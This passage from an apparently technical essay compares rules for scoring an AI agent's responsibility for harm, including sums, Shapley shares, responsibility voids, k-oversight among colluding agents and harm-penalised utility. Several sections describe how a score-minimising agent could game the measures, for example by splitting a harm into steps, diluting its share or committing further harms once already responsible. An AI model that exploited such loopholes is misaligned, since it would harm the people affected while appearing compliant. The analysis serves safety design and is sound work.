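After a first contribution of 0.9, a second of the same size adds 0.9 under the sum, 0.09 under the modified product, and nothing under the average or the maximum. A repair lowers the score only under the average, where it halves the score of an operator who has ignored one warning. Under the modified product, an operator who ignores two warnings without a breakdown and then repairs the machine scores 0.99, the same as one whose machine breaks after the second ignored warning. This fits the view that luck should not reduce responsibility.

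The third warning is more troubling because an operator that has already ignored two warnings adds only 0.01 to its score by making the breakdown certain. Whether the agent still counts its old contributions at that point is a separate question about planning, but if it does, almost any benefit from another hour of production would outweigh that increase.

The modified product also gives the wrong totals to an operator that plans ahead. A plan to ignore one, two or three warnings breaks the machine with probability 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The operator can compare these plans by averaging the final score over the possible outcomes. If it plans to ignore two warnings, the machine breaks at the first with probability 0.9, giving a score of 0.9, and otherwise the score is 0.99. The expected score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.909. Ignoring all three gives 0.9091. The three plans have almost the same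 expected score, although the machine's chance of survival falls from 0.1 to 0.

With the sum, the expected scores are 0.9, 0.99 and 1, which equal the probabilities of a breakdown. The sum can reach 2.8 in a single history, but that history is rare enough that the expected score still equals the probability.

This match doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. A decision's contribution is how much it raises the lowest likelihood of harm that the agent can still achieve. Chance events with known probabilities can raise or lower that likelihood, but they leave it unchanged on average. So the expected sum of contributions is the probability of harm under the agent's plan, minus the lowest probability it could have achieved at the start. This result holds when such events are the only source of uncertainty and the agent always knows where it is in the tree. Hiller and colleagues do not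 mention this result, which is a stronger argument for the sum than any of their axioms.

### The falling cost of further wrongdoing

The modified product has a worse fault when an agent can harm several people. Suppose an agent can perform two acts. Each brings a benefit of 0.5 and contributes 0.9 to an injury to a different person. The agent's utility is its total benefit minus its responsibility score, which has a weight of 1. If it does nothing, its utility is 0. The table shows its utility if it performs one act or both. This calculation is new and does not come from Hiller and colleagues.

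| Acts performed | Sum | Average | Maximum | Modified product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Both | −0.8 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.01 |
| Three, if there is a third | −1.2 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.501 |

Under the modified product, the agent refuses to perform one act, because 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, but performs two, because 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Performing three gives it even higher utility. The average and the maximum have the same fault to a greater degree. The sum is the only rule under which the agent refuses regardless of how many acts are available.

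An agent that considers one act at a time would refuse the first and so never reach the second. But suppose that it has already contributed 0.9 to an injury, perhaps through a careless mistake. The penalty for the next act is then only 0.09 and the benefit is 0.5, so the agent gains 0.41 by injuring someone else. An agent that had not contributed to any injury would refuse the same act.

Increasing the weight only raises the number of acts at which the problem appears. With a weight of 10, the agent refuses up to 19 such acts but accepts 20, because the benefits have no upper limit and the penalty can never exceed 10. The bounded sum fails for the same reason. With a weight of 1, the agent is indifferent between doing both acts and doing neither, and it gains 0.5 by doing three.

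The rule's fault is that it scores two injured people as if they were one. If both acts threatened the same person with the same injury, accepting both would not be a fault. Two independent risks of 0.9 would give that person a 0.99 probability of injury, and a designer who chooses a weight of 1 has decided that a benefit of 1 makes up for one certain injury.

A designer can make the same mistake before combining the contributions. In Hiller and colleagues' trees, each ending is either undesirable or not, so an ending with two injured people counts no more than an ending with one. If the designer marks every ending in which anyone is injured as undesirable, the first act raises the likelihood of such an ending from 0 to 0.9, and the second raises it only from 0.9 to 0.99. The second act then contributes 0.09, and even the sum of the contributions is only 0.99. To avoid this, the designer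 has to mark endings separately for each person and measure the contributions to each injury. The second act then contributes 0.9 to the second person's injury, as the table assumes.

### Splitting a wrong into steps

The rules also give different results when an agent does harm gradually. Suppose a robot can unbolt a safety rail in one step, which raises the probability of a fall by 0.9, or in nine steps that each raise it by 0.1. Under the sum, the score is 0.9 either way. Under the modified product, nine steps score 1 − 0.9⁹ = 0.61, so the robot lowers its score by splitting up the work. The average and the maximum fall to 0.1. As the steps get smaller, the average and the maximum approach 0, while the modified product levels off at about 0.59.

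Merging two consecutive decisions by the same agent into one can also hide a difference that matters. Heitzig and Hiller question an axiom that would allow such merging, using the case of a former lifeguard who passes a stranger having a heart attack. Helping at once saves the stranger. If the lifeguard hesitates and then tries to help, the attempt may come too late, and nobody can give a probability for that. Merging seems harmless when someone decides to turn left and then how far to turn, but a lifeguard who hesitates and then walks on has arguably failed twice.

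Under the formulas for risk taking and negligence, hesitating contributes 1 because it might then be too late. Walking on contributes another 1 because a late attempt might have worked, while making that attempt contributes 0.

| After hesitating | Sum | Average | Maximum | Modified product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to help | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Walks on | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the modified product or the maximum, the responsibility score gives a robot in the lifeguard's position no reason to help once it has hesitated. Hiller and colleagues want the "annihilating one" axiom to stop an agent from diluting full responsibility, but the axiom also means that a fully responsible agent's later decisions cannot change its score. The average gives the robot a reason to help, but only because the attempt dilutes its responsibility for the earlier failure.

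The sum gives the robot an undiluted reason to help. Its decision depends on the difference between a score of 1 and a score of 2. If the score were a verdict on the lifeguard, one could fairly object that 2 is too high for one death, and that it combines two incompatible scenarios, one in which a late attempt fails and one in which it works.

### Which rule to use

The right rule depends on whether the contributions concern one harm or several, and on how the designer measured them. Suppose a robot risks the same harm twice by removing two bolts from a rail. Each missing bolt alone would make a child fall with probability 0.9, and the two risks are independent. If the designer scores each removal as though the other bolt were still in place, both contributions are 0.9. The modified product then gives the correct probability of a fall, 0.99, while the sum gives 1.8. If the designer instead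 uses a decision tree, which scores the second removal with the first bolt already missing, the contributions are 0.9 and 0.09. The sum then gives the correct 0.99, while the modified product gives 0.909 because it discounts the second removal twice.

| Case | Rule |
|---|---|
| Independent risks of one harm, each measured as if it were the only one | Modified product |
| Risks of one harm, each measured from where earlier decisions left things | Sum |
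| Harms to several distinct victims | A separate score for each victim, then the sum of those scores |
| Several records of what is really one decision | Maximum |
| A comparison of how careful agents were per decision | Average, for judging only |

Taking the maximum suits a robot that reconsiders many times a second whether to leave a gate open, if the designer scores every reconsideration for the same risk. Ten scores of 0.9 then describe a single choice, and adding them up would give a robot with a faster processor a larger penalty for that choice. The average can help an inspector compare two robots that made different numbers of decisions, but a robot that tries to lower its own average has an incentive to add harmless decisions.

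A designer can use different rules at different levels. Suppose a robot takes two independent risks with one child, each scoring 0.9 on its own, and one risk scoring 0.5 with another child. The modified product gives the first child a score of 0.99, and the second child's score is 0.5. Adding the two scores gives 1.49, the expected number of injured children.

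## Dividing responsibility among several agents

Scoring each victim separately handles multiple harms, but we still need a rule for scoring several agents who cause the same harm. If two robots together push a child into the lake, a designer could give each robot a score of 1, split a single 1 between them, or give both 0 because neither alone could have kept the child dry. For an agent that tries to keep its score low, this choice determines how much it gains by refusing to take part. Calculations below without a citation are new.

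### Should the shares add up to one?

Suppose two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed. If their shares of responsibility must add up to 1 and nothing distinguishes the shooters, each gets 0.5. That seems too low, because each did everything a lone murderer does. Dividing responsibility this way also gives a shooter a reason to recruit a second one, which halves the first shooter's score without helping the victim. A designer can keep the group's total within 1 without dividing responsibility, because the modified product of two scores of 1 is 1.

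Shares that add up to the total are still useful for dividing a fixed amount, such as the compensation for one death. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. An agent's Shapley value is how much the result changes when that agent joins the group, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, apply this to harm. For a group A, they let v(A) be the probability of the harm if the members of A act as they did and everyone else does their best to prevent it. In their example, two cars approach a junction on a snowy road and neither brakes, so they crash. If the first car had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and the second car would have failed with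 probability 0.6. This gives

- v(both cars) = 1
- v(first car) = 0.6, because the second car would have braked
- v(second car) = 0.2, because the first car would have braked
- v(nobody) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

| | Change if it joins first | Change if it joins second | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Second car | 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.24 |

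The first car has the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. The shares add up to 0.88 rather than 1, since even two careful cars would have crashed with probability 0.12. Risk taking, which measures an action by the scenario in which it falls furthest short, uses the larger of each car's two changes instead of their average. This gives 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to 1.2.

Mu and Najib prove that their shares have three fairness properties. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the avoidable part of the harm. Symmetry means that two agents who make the same difference to every group get equal shares. The null player property means that an agent who makes no difference to any group gets 0. By Shapley's original theorem, the Shapley value is the only rule that has these three properties and additivity, which lets one add up an agent's shares from separate games.

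Mu and Najib also claim two properties that do not hold. One is monotonicity. Under this property, if one outcome implies another and the broader outcome is avoidable, an agent's share for the broader outcome is at least as large as its share for the narrower one. Suppose factory A kills the fish in one lake and factory B kills the fish in another. Factory A's share for the deaths in its own lake is 1, but its share for "fish die in at least one lake" is 0.5, because factory B's dumping was also enough to cause that outcome. The published proof assumes that raising v for every group raises every share, but a share depends on the differences between values of v.

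The other claim is that an agent's share for "X or Y" cannot exceed its share for X plus its share for Y. This fails when one robot releases a heavy cart and a second robot steers it towards the left of two children. The first robot's share is 0.5 for hitting the left child and 0 for hitting the right child, but 1 for hitting at least one of them, since releasing the cart made that certain. So a designer can halve or double an agent's share by rewording the harm. Scoring each victim separately avoids the halving in the lake example, but here it gives the first robot a total of 0.5 instead of 1.

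### Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern do not require shares to add up. Their degree of responsibility for an agent whose action was a cause is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things one would have to change to make that agent's action decisive. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch before any remaining supporter's vote decided the result, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six supporters is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

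| Case | Degree of each agent | Total of the degrees | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate wins 11 to 0 | 1/6 | 1.83 | 1/11 |
| Candidate wins 6 to 5 | 1 for each supporter | 6 | 1/6 for each supporter |
| Two shooters, and it takes both bullets to kill | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Two shooters, and either bullet kills | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The degree of responsibility measures how close each agent came to deciding the outcome, so it distinguishes the two kinds of shooting, while the Shapley value is the same for both. But it does not support the intuition that each shooter is more than half responsible when either bullet would kill. With ten such shooters, each has a degree of 1/10.

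Psychologists have tested whether people judge in this way when they assign individuals responsibility for a joint result. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) argues that how close a person's contribution came to being decisive explains only part of these judgements, and that people also consider how important the contribution seemed before anyone acted. An experiment that varied both factors supported a model that combines them. Importance beforehand is also the more useful factor for an agent that has yet to choose. However, such experiments are evidence about how people will judge a robot, and the robot they judge most favourably may not be the one that does the least harm.

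### How the choice of score affects a group

Suppose ten factories stand beside a river, and the fish die only if all ten dump their waste. Each factory gains 0.5 by dumping and loses an amount equal to its responsibility score.

| Score | If all ten dump, each scores | What the factories do | Total gain | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley share | 0.1 | All dump | 5 | Die |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree | 1 | Nine dump and one holds back | 4.5 | Live |
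| Risk taking | 1 | None dump | 0 | Live |

Shapley shares assign each factory a tenth of the harm, so its incentive to prevent the harm is also a tenth as large. Each factory therefore comes out 0.4 ahead by dumping, even though any one of them could save the fish, which are worth 1 on the designer's scale, by giving up 0.5.

Measuring responsibility by risk taking leads to the opposite mistake. A factory scores 1 for dumping even if another factory will hold back, because it can't count on that. As a result nobody dumps, although nine could have done so safely. If the designer subtracts 1 for the fish, the totals in the table are 4, 4.5 and 0, so the excess caution does more harm than the loss of the fish. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility gives the best total, but it doesn't help the factories work out which of them will hold back.

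### Making sure that someone is responsible

Braham and van Hees set three conditions for moral responsibility. The agent must be capable of moral judgement, its action must have been a cause of the outcome, and the agent must have had a reasonable opportunity to avoid being a cause. An action counts as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set sufficient for the outcome. Parker and colleagues apply this causal condition to groups of agents and call it contributive responsibility. An agent bears it if some group's actions guaranteed the outcome but would not have guaranteed it without that agent's action.

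In one example, three men push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. No one man could have saved the car by stopping, but all three bear contributive responsibility, because any two of them pushing guaranteed the fall and one pushing alone would not have.

Parker and colleagues prove that at least one agent always bears contributive responsibility for an avoidable outcome. The actions of all the agents together guaranteed the outcome, but an empty group cannot guarantee an avoidable one. Removing agents from the full group one by one must therefore end the guarantee at some point, and the agent whose removal ends it bears contributive responsibility. However, this kind of responsibility has no degrees, so if ten agents each do something sufficient to cause a harm, all ten are fully responsible.

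A responsibility void is a case in which a bad outcome was avoidable but nobody is responsible for it. Such voids are harder to rule out when a group votes on the reasons for a decision rather than on the decision itself. Suppose a job candidate must meet three criteria, and each of three panel members thinks the candidate fails a different one. All three would reject the candidate, but each criterion passes by two votes to one, so the panel appoints the candidate. It is hard to say which of the three is responsible for the appointment.

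One might instead hold different people responsible for different aspects of the decision, which Braham and van Hees call fragmentation. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, report Braham and van Hees's main result that, in this setting, a procedure with no voids and no fragmentation must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the decision. They also report a related result by Naumov and Tao for decisions that take several steps. If everyone knows everything that has happened so far, a procedure has no voids exactly when, on every path, some agent can at some point settle the decision either way.

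These results, which seem to make shared power hard to combine with clear responsibility, cover only particular kinds of procedure. Jiang and Naumov give an example in which taking turns is enough to make someone responsible for a failure. A dance team needs a man and a woman in the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles each own red, white and blue costumes, and they choose without consulting one another. If all three colours differ, the organisers disqualify the team, but nobody could have ensured a match alone, so nobody is responsible. If Bob and Charles choose first and Ann sees their choices, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible for a failure. If Ann chooses first, Bob second and Charles last, both men can match her, so both are responsible.

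### Voids and unavoidable responsibility

The opposite of a void is responsibility that an agent can't avoid whatever it does. A measure has knowledge symmetry if an action contributes the same amount in all situations the agent can't tell apart. Hiller and colleagues prove that any such measure must allow either voids or unavoidable responsibility.

In the example of the two cars on the two-lane street, nothing in the decision tree distinguishes left from right, so suppose a responsibility measure gives each car the same score whichever way it swerves. If that score is above 0 for either car, that car has no blameless option. If it is 0 for both, they can have an avoidable crash for which the total responsibility is 0. The risk-taking measure gives each car 1 and the negligence measure gives each car 0, so each measure has one of these faults.

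Unavoidable responsibility does little harm to an agent's choices, because a score of 1 for both options gives the agent no reason to prefer either. A void does not harm them here either. But neither score gives the cars a reason to choose one side, because the tree leaves out the law. If the designer adds the duty to keep right and scores only going left, both the unavoidable responsibility and the void disappear, because each car can avoid responsibility by keeping right, and every crash involves a car that went left.

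### Two factories and a river

A stricter test of responsibility produces more voids. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) hold an agent responsible for a harm only if it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. They apply this test to two factories that can dump waste into a river, where 15 kg kills the fish. The table compares their test with three other measures when both factories dump at once.

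| Waste held by A and B | Could have prevented it for certain | Chockler and Halpern's degree | Shapley share | Risk taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg and 10 kg | Both | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| 20 kg and 10 kg | A only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 20 kg and 20 kg | Neither | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

The last row shows a void, which Jiang and Naumov call a responsibility gap. Each factory can point out that the other might have killed the fish anyway. With 20 kg per factory, the void occurs in all three cases where the fish are killed: only A dumps, only B dumps, or both do.

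Now suppose that A acts first and B sees what A did. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible, because B could have saved the fish for certain. The gap then remains only in the two cases where A dumps. Jiang and Naumov compare this to road rules such as "give way" signs, which make it clear who is responsible for a collision by putting drivers' decisions in order.

Even when agents act in turn, this test can find none of them responsible. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it, and the board decides first. If the board refuses, the governor can't overrule it. But the board could not have guaranteed clemency, since the governor might have refused, so under this test neither is responsible for executing an innocent person.

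Higher-order responsibility is meant to cover the remaining cases. An agent is second-order responsible if nobody is responsible in the ordinary way and this agent could have made sure that somebody would be. When factory A dumps first, it is second-order responsible, because if it had held back, any death of the fish would have been B's responsibility. The clemency board is second-order responsible for the same reason. Jiang and Naumov also give the example of a conference paper that receives no review because nobody assigned a reviewer. No reviewer is at fault, but the committee's chair is second-order responsible.

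With three factories that hold 20 kg each and act in the order A, B, C, even second-order responsibility leaves a gap. If A dumps, B could no longer have ensured that someone would be responsible, and A could not have ensured it either, because B might have dumped next. A is then third-order responsible, because it could have prevented this gap by not dumping. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once, in a fixed order, and some combination of their choices avoids the harm, then somebody is responsible at order n or lower. An earlier result by Shi for more general games, applied to this setting, gives an order of 2ⁿ − 1, which is 1,023 for ten agents instead of 10.

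Finding out whether a lower order is enough can be hard. For order d, the question has 2d + 1 layers that alternate between "for every choice" and "there is a choice", starting with "for every choice". Jiang and Naumov prove that the problem is as hard as any question of that form.

Higher-order responsibility can single out one agent where blaming a group cannot. Suppose A holds back and then B and C both dump. The smallest group that could have saved the fish is B and C together, so each can blame the other, but second-order responsibility falls on B alone. Yet a designer may not need the extra orders. In each of these examples with turns, risk taking already gives 1 to the agent that higher-order responsibility singles out and 0 to those who acted after the harm had become certain. This is because risk taking depends on whether the agent's choice would have mattered in some scenario, not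 on whether the agent could have guaranteed prevention.

### Giving several agents the power to prevent a harm

A designer can also close responsibility gaps by changing who controls which decisions. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) gives an example with three factories and three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste into one of two neighbouring lakes, and the fish in a lake die if two factories choose it. If the factories act in turn under separate owners, the second factory can make fish deaths unavoidable even though it had no sure way to prevent them. Putting the second and third factories under one company closes this gap, because that company can always ensure that each factory uses a different lake. Putting the first and second under one company doesn't close it.

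Naumov's two papers with Jiang treat responsibility shared by several agents as a drawback, because each may blame the others or leave them to intervene. Mohsen and Naumov make it a design goal. A system has k-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents, meaning agents who each had a way to prevent it at some point. In one example, two AI agents each control three of six factories around three lakes, and four loads of waste in a lake kill its fish. Each agent's factories can send at most two loads to the same lake, so either agent can keep all the fish alive by sending one load to each lake. Both agents are therefore responsible if fish die.

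They prove that whenever some division of control gives k-oversight, a division among just k agents does too, and they give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one. Oversight by k + 1 agents protects against k colluding agents, since one agent able to prevent the harm remains.

That protection depends on the remaining agent having an incentive to use its power, which brings back the problem of divided scores. If k agents could each have prevented a harm and none did, each one's Shapley share is 1/k, so adding overseers weakens each one's incentive to act. A designer who wants redundancy should give every overseer the full score.

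### Agents that minimise their own scores

Parker and colleagues prove that agents who can't communicate, and who each look only at their own responsibility, will avoid a harm unless it is inevitable, provided that no agent's plan anticipates passive responsibility. This means that, whatever the others do, no agent's plan would allow a harm that the agent could have prevented.

The proof builds on contributive responsibility. Suppose an avoidable harm happened. Then some agent belongs to a group that guaranteed the harm, and the rest of the group did not guarantee it alone. So even if the rest of the group keeps to its actions, this agent and everyone outside the group could together act in a way that avoids the harm. If the outsiders act that way but the agent follows its original plan, the group again guarantees the harm, although the agent could have prevented it. The agent's plan therefore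 did anticipate passive responsibility, which contradicts the assumption.

This works for the factories with 20 kg each, even though neither can protect the fish alone. A factory that dumps might be the only one to do so, and it alone would then have killed the fish. Holding back avoids this risk, so both hold back. If both had dumped, neither would have been passively responsible afterwards, because the other's waste would have killed the fish anyway. So even when no agent would be responsible afterwards, each can still have a reason to avoid the harm, provided it considers what the others might do.

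The condition is hard to meet, though. On the two-lane street, either swerve carries a risk of responsibility, so the theorem does not apply and the cars may crash. In another of Parker and colleagues' examples, two vehicles reach a junction and each can move or wait at each of two steps. The only plan that never risks passive responsibility for a collision is to wait both times. If both vehicles follow this plan, they avoid a collision but never cross, and the researchers count a vehicle that only waits as actively responsible for its own failure to cross.

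### Minimal responsibility and minimal regret

Agents usually care about more than one outcome. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) extends passive responsibility to several values, which the designer can rank by priority. It compares two results by the number of values satisfied minus the number violated at the highest priority, and uses lower priorities only to break ties. An agent is passively responsible for everything that would have turned out differently if it had chosen some other strategy and the other agents had behaved the same way. Before acting, the agent considers the worst set of outcomes it could be responsible for under each strategy.

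The researchers look at one course of events at a time because combining the avoidable failures from every possible course can make a better strategy look worse. In their example, a cleaning robot has five tasks and a customer may get in its way. One strategy always completes four tasks, but which task it misses depends on the customer. Another always completes the same three. Counted across all the possibilities, the first strategy has three different avoidable failures and the second has only two.

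Their theorem is that a strategy minimises anticipated passive responsibility exactly when it minimises the worst regret, the shortfall from the best the agent could have achieved given what the others did. Risk taking led to the same rule for a single decision. The proof is short because the two quantities are the same set, so the theorem doesn't show that responsibility leads to better decisions than regret does. A designer who adopts this form of responsibility also adopts the known weakness of minimax regret, which ignores how likely each scenario is. The researchers accept that another strategy might do better overall, but their model has no probabilities with which to show this.

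They also consider excuses. An agent has an excuse for not using an alternative strategy if the other agents might have acted in a way that made its own choice better. Responsibility without an excuse is "inexcusable". A strategy minimises inexcusable responsibility exactly when no other strategy dominates it, meaning that no other strategy does at least as well in every scenario and better in some. There is always at least one strategy that minimises both forms of responsibility, and they recommend choosing such a strategy.

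Requiring only that each factory have an excuse does not stop them from killing the fish. Suppose each factory holds 20 kg and ranks living fish first and profit second. If the other factory dumps, the fish die anyway, and dumping at least brings a profit. So dumping is not dominated, and a factory that kills the fish has an excuse. Minimising regret still rules out dumping, because the worst regret from dumping is dead fish, and the worst from holding back is only a lost profit. The example of two cars on the street shows both sides of Hiller and colleagues' dilemma. Neither car can avoid passive responsibility, but each always has an excuse, so neither is inexcusably responsible, which leaves a void.

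### Trading a share of responsibility against reward

Mu and Najib study agents that will accept some responsibility for enough reward. Each agent's utility is its expected reward minus its Shapley share multiplied by a responsibility weight, λ. The agents are in a Nash equilibrium if none can raise its utility by changing only its own strategy. Mu and Najib prove that a computer can calculate the shares using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the model. They claim the same for finding an equilibrium, though not necessarily a safe one, when the outcome is reaching, or never reaching, a given kind of state.

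Their argument for equilibria also has a weak step. It treats the probability of harm as a linear function of the probabilities with which an agent chooses its actions, so that mixing two actions is never worse than the worse of them. This holds for the cars, which act once, but it can fail for an agent that faces the same choice twice and uses the same probabilities both times. Suppose holding back lowers the agent's utility by 1 each time, failing to hold back causes an irreversible harm and prevents any further choice, and λ is 3. Always holding back gives a utility of −2 and never holding back gives −3, but holding back with probability 0.25 gives −3.125.

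The paper's worked example has a more basic fault. It returns to the snowy junction and finds an equilibrium in which the first car brakes with probability 0.42 and the second with probability 0.625. But the formulas used to find this equilibrium set the probability of a crash to 0 when neither car brakes. It should be 1, as in the earlier example.

The equilibrium is easy to recalculate. Mu and Najib give the first car 3 for braking and 2 for not braking, and the second car 1 for braking and 3 for not braking. A crash costs them 3 and 1. The first car does better by braking whatever the second car does. Given that, the second car gains 2 by not braking, but it raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.2. This costs it 0.08 in expected damage and gives it a responsibility share of 0.08, so it brakes only if

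0.08 + 0.08λ > 2

which requires λ to be above 24. With the weight of 10 that Mu and Najib use, the second car never brakes, just as it wouldn't if responsibility had no weight at all.

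## Weighing responsibility against the agent's other goals

An agent that did nothing but minimise its responsibility score would avoid most useful work, so the designer has to combine the score with the agent's other goals. With U for ordinary utility and R for the responsibility score, the main options are:

- Weighting: choose the option with the highest value of U − λR, where λ is the responsibility weight.
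- A cap: choose the highest U among the options whose R is no greater than a limit, t.
- Absolute priority: choose the lowest R, and use U only to break ties.

As before, calculations without a citation are new.

### One errand under each rule

Suppose a robot has to carry medicine along a jetty where a child is playing. It can wait for the child to leave, walk past, or run past. In the table, U is the benefit to the patient and R is the known probability that the robot knocks the child into the water.

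| Option | U | R | U − λR, λ = 1 | U − λR, λ = 10 | Within a cap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Walk | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Run | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.2 | No |

With a weight λ, the robot runs if λ is below 4.3, walks if λ is between 4.3 and 16.7, and waits if λ is higher. With the cap instead, it walks, and under absolute priority, it waits.

The rules differ most when the stakes change. Suppose the patient is critically ill and every benefit is 100 times as large. With a weight of λ = 10, the robot now runs, because 80 − 1 is more than 50 − 0.3. With the cap it still walks, and under absolute priority it still waits while the patient gets worse. A designer who thinks a large enough benefit can justify the risk to the child therefore needs a weight rather than a cap or absolute priority.

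A cap can also lead a robot to choose a compromise that it would not choose under any weight. If walking were worth only 0.2 to the patient, a robot with a weight would run for any λ below 8 and wait for any λ above 8, but a robot with the cap would still walk. The cap has to apply to each choice, because if it applied only to the average risk, the robot could run on two days out of seven and walk on the other five.

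Below the limit, a cap gives the robot no reason to reduce risk further. Suppose keeping to the far side of the jetty would cut the risk of walking from 0.03 to 0.001 but reduce the robot's utility by 0.01. With the cap alone, the robot wouldn't do it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, makes a similar objection that agents that ignore improbable states are indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. The designer can avoid this indifference by using a weight as well as a cap.

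### Harm-penalised utility

The best-developed version of the weighted rule penalises harm instead of responsibility. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) start from a standard philosophical account that an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. They make this precise by comparing the action with a default action, ā, that the designer chooses.

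Suppose the agent takes action a and the result is y. A causal model gives the probability of each result y* that the default would have produced instead, given what did happen. The harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y* under ā | a, y) × max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y))

and the benefit, b(a, y), is the same sum with the two utilities swapped. U describes the preferences of the person affected, not those of the agent.

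Their main example has two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. Under treatment 1, half of the uncured 40% recover anyway, so both treatments have a recovery rate of 0.8. But treatment 1 never kills a patient who would have lived without it, while treatment 2 does with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, assuming the allergy is independent of whether the patient would recover untreated.

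| Choice | Recovery | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Harm-penalised utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment (default) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.1λ |

An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between the treatments, and the proof takes only a few steps. For any two numbers u and u*,

max(0, u − u*) − max(0, u* − u) = u − u*

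Let u be the utility of what happened and u* the utility under the default. Averaging both sides over all the possible results gives

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a]

Expected utility therefore depends only on benefit minus harm. Here, one action has 0.1 more benefit than the other and also 0.1 more harm, so the two have the same expected utility.

To break the tie, Richens and colleagues subtract the harm a second time, with a weight. The harm-penalised utility is V = U − λh, and its expected value is

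E[V | a] = E[U | ā] + E[b | a] − (1 + λ)E[h | a]

An agent with λ = 0 is indifferent to harm, while one with λ = 2 accepts one unit of expected harm only in exchange for at least three units of expected benefit.

In another example, an AI assistant manages Alice's 80-dollar investment, which has an expected return of 100 dollars with a standard deviation of 100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add 10 dollars, or cancel the investment and return the 80 dollars. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which also multiplies any loss by 20.

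The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for variance, but an assistant with that penalty never takes the free 10 dollars. Depending on the size of the penalty, it either multiplies the investment by at least 1.6 or cancels it. The variance includes market swings that the assistant did not cause, and adding 10 dollars does nothing to reduce them. A harm-averse assistant, whose default is to leave the investment alone, multiplies by 20 if λ is below about 11.9 and otherwise takes the 10 dollars. (The appendix understates the harm of shrinking or cancelling the investment. For shrinking it to nothing it gives about 60 dollars, when Alice loses an expected return of 100. Correcting this doesn't change what the assistant does.)

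Richens and colleagues also apply the method to a model, fitted to data from randomised trials, of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole. The default is to give no drug. Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowers the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. Some doses below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and lose only 2% of the improvement in symptoms.

A fixed penalty for deaths after treatment 2 would give the same result in the original example, but it can fail when the environment changes. Richens and colleagues prove that any objective based only on actions and results will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment, provided that results matter enough to the person affected. For example, if the disease mutates and kills everyone who goes untreated, treatment 2 no longer kills anyone who would have lived. It now saves 80% of patients, while treatment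 1 saves 60%. An agent that still subtracts 2 for each death after treatment 2 scores that treatment at 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which is below 0.6, so it chooses treatment 1.

### Harm compared with a default, and contribution compared with the best option

The tree measures of contribution compare an action with the best one available, while harm-penalised utility compares it with a default. The difference matters when an agent can prevent two harms by causing one. Suppose a robot can stop two children from falling into a lake only by pushing in a third, and falling in lowers a child's utility by 1. If the designer scores each child separately, pushing contributes 1 and standing by contributes 2, because the robot could have kept the first two dry. A robot that minimises its total contribution therefore pushes.

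With "leave everyone alone" as the default, pushing has a benefit of 2 and a harm of 1. The robot pushes only if 2 is greater than 1 + λ, so any λ above 1 stops it. A designer can make an agent treat causing a harm as worse than allowing one by choosing the right default, but not by using the tree measures. However, an agent that takes the default does no harm by definition, so if a child has already fallen in and the default is to do nothing, walking away has a harm of 0. The designer then has to make rescue the default, which amounts to writing in a duty to rescue.

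Harm-penalised utility also doesn't correct a bad utility function. With the utilities that Yun and colleagues give the lake robot, pushing the child in and then rescuing them has a total utility of 0.3, while leaving the child alone has a total of 0. The push and rescue count as a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, so no value of λ stops the robot from pushing the child. The penalty works only if U reflects the child's own preference for staying dry.

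### Objections to the default action

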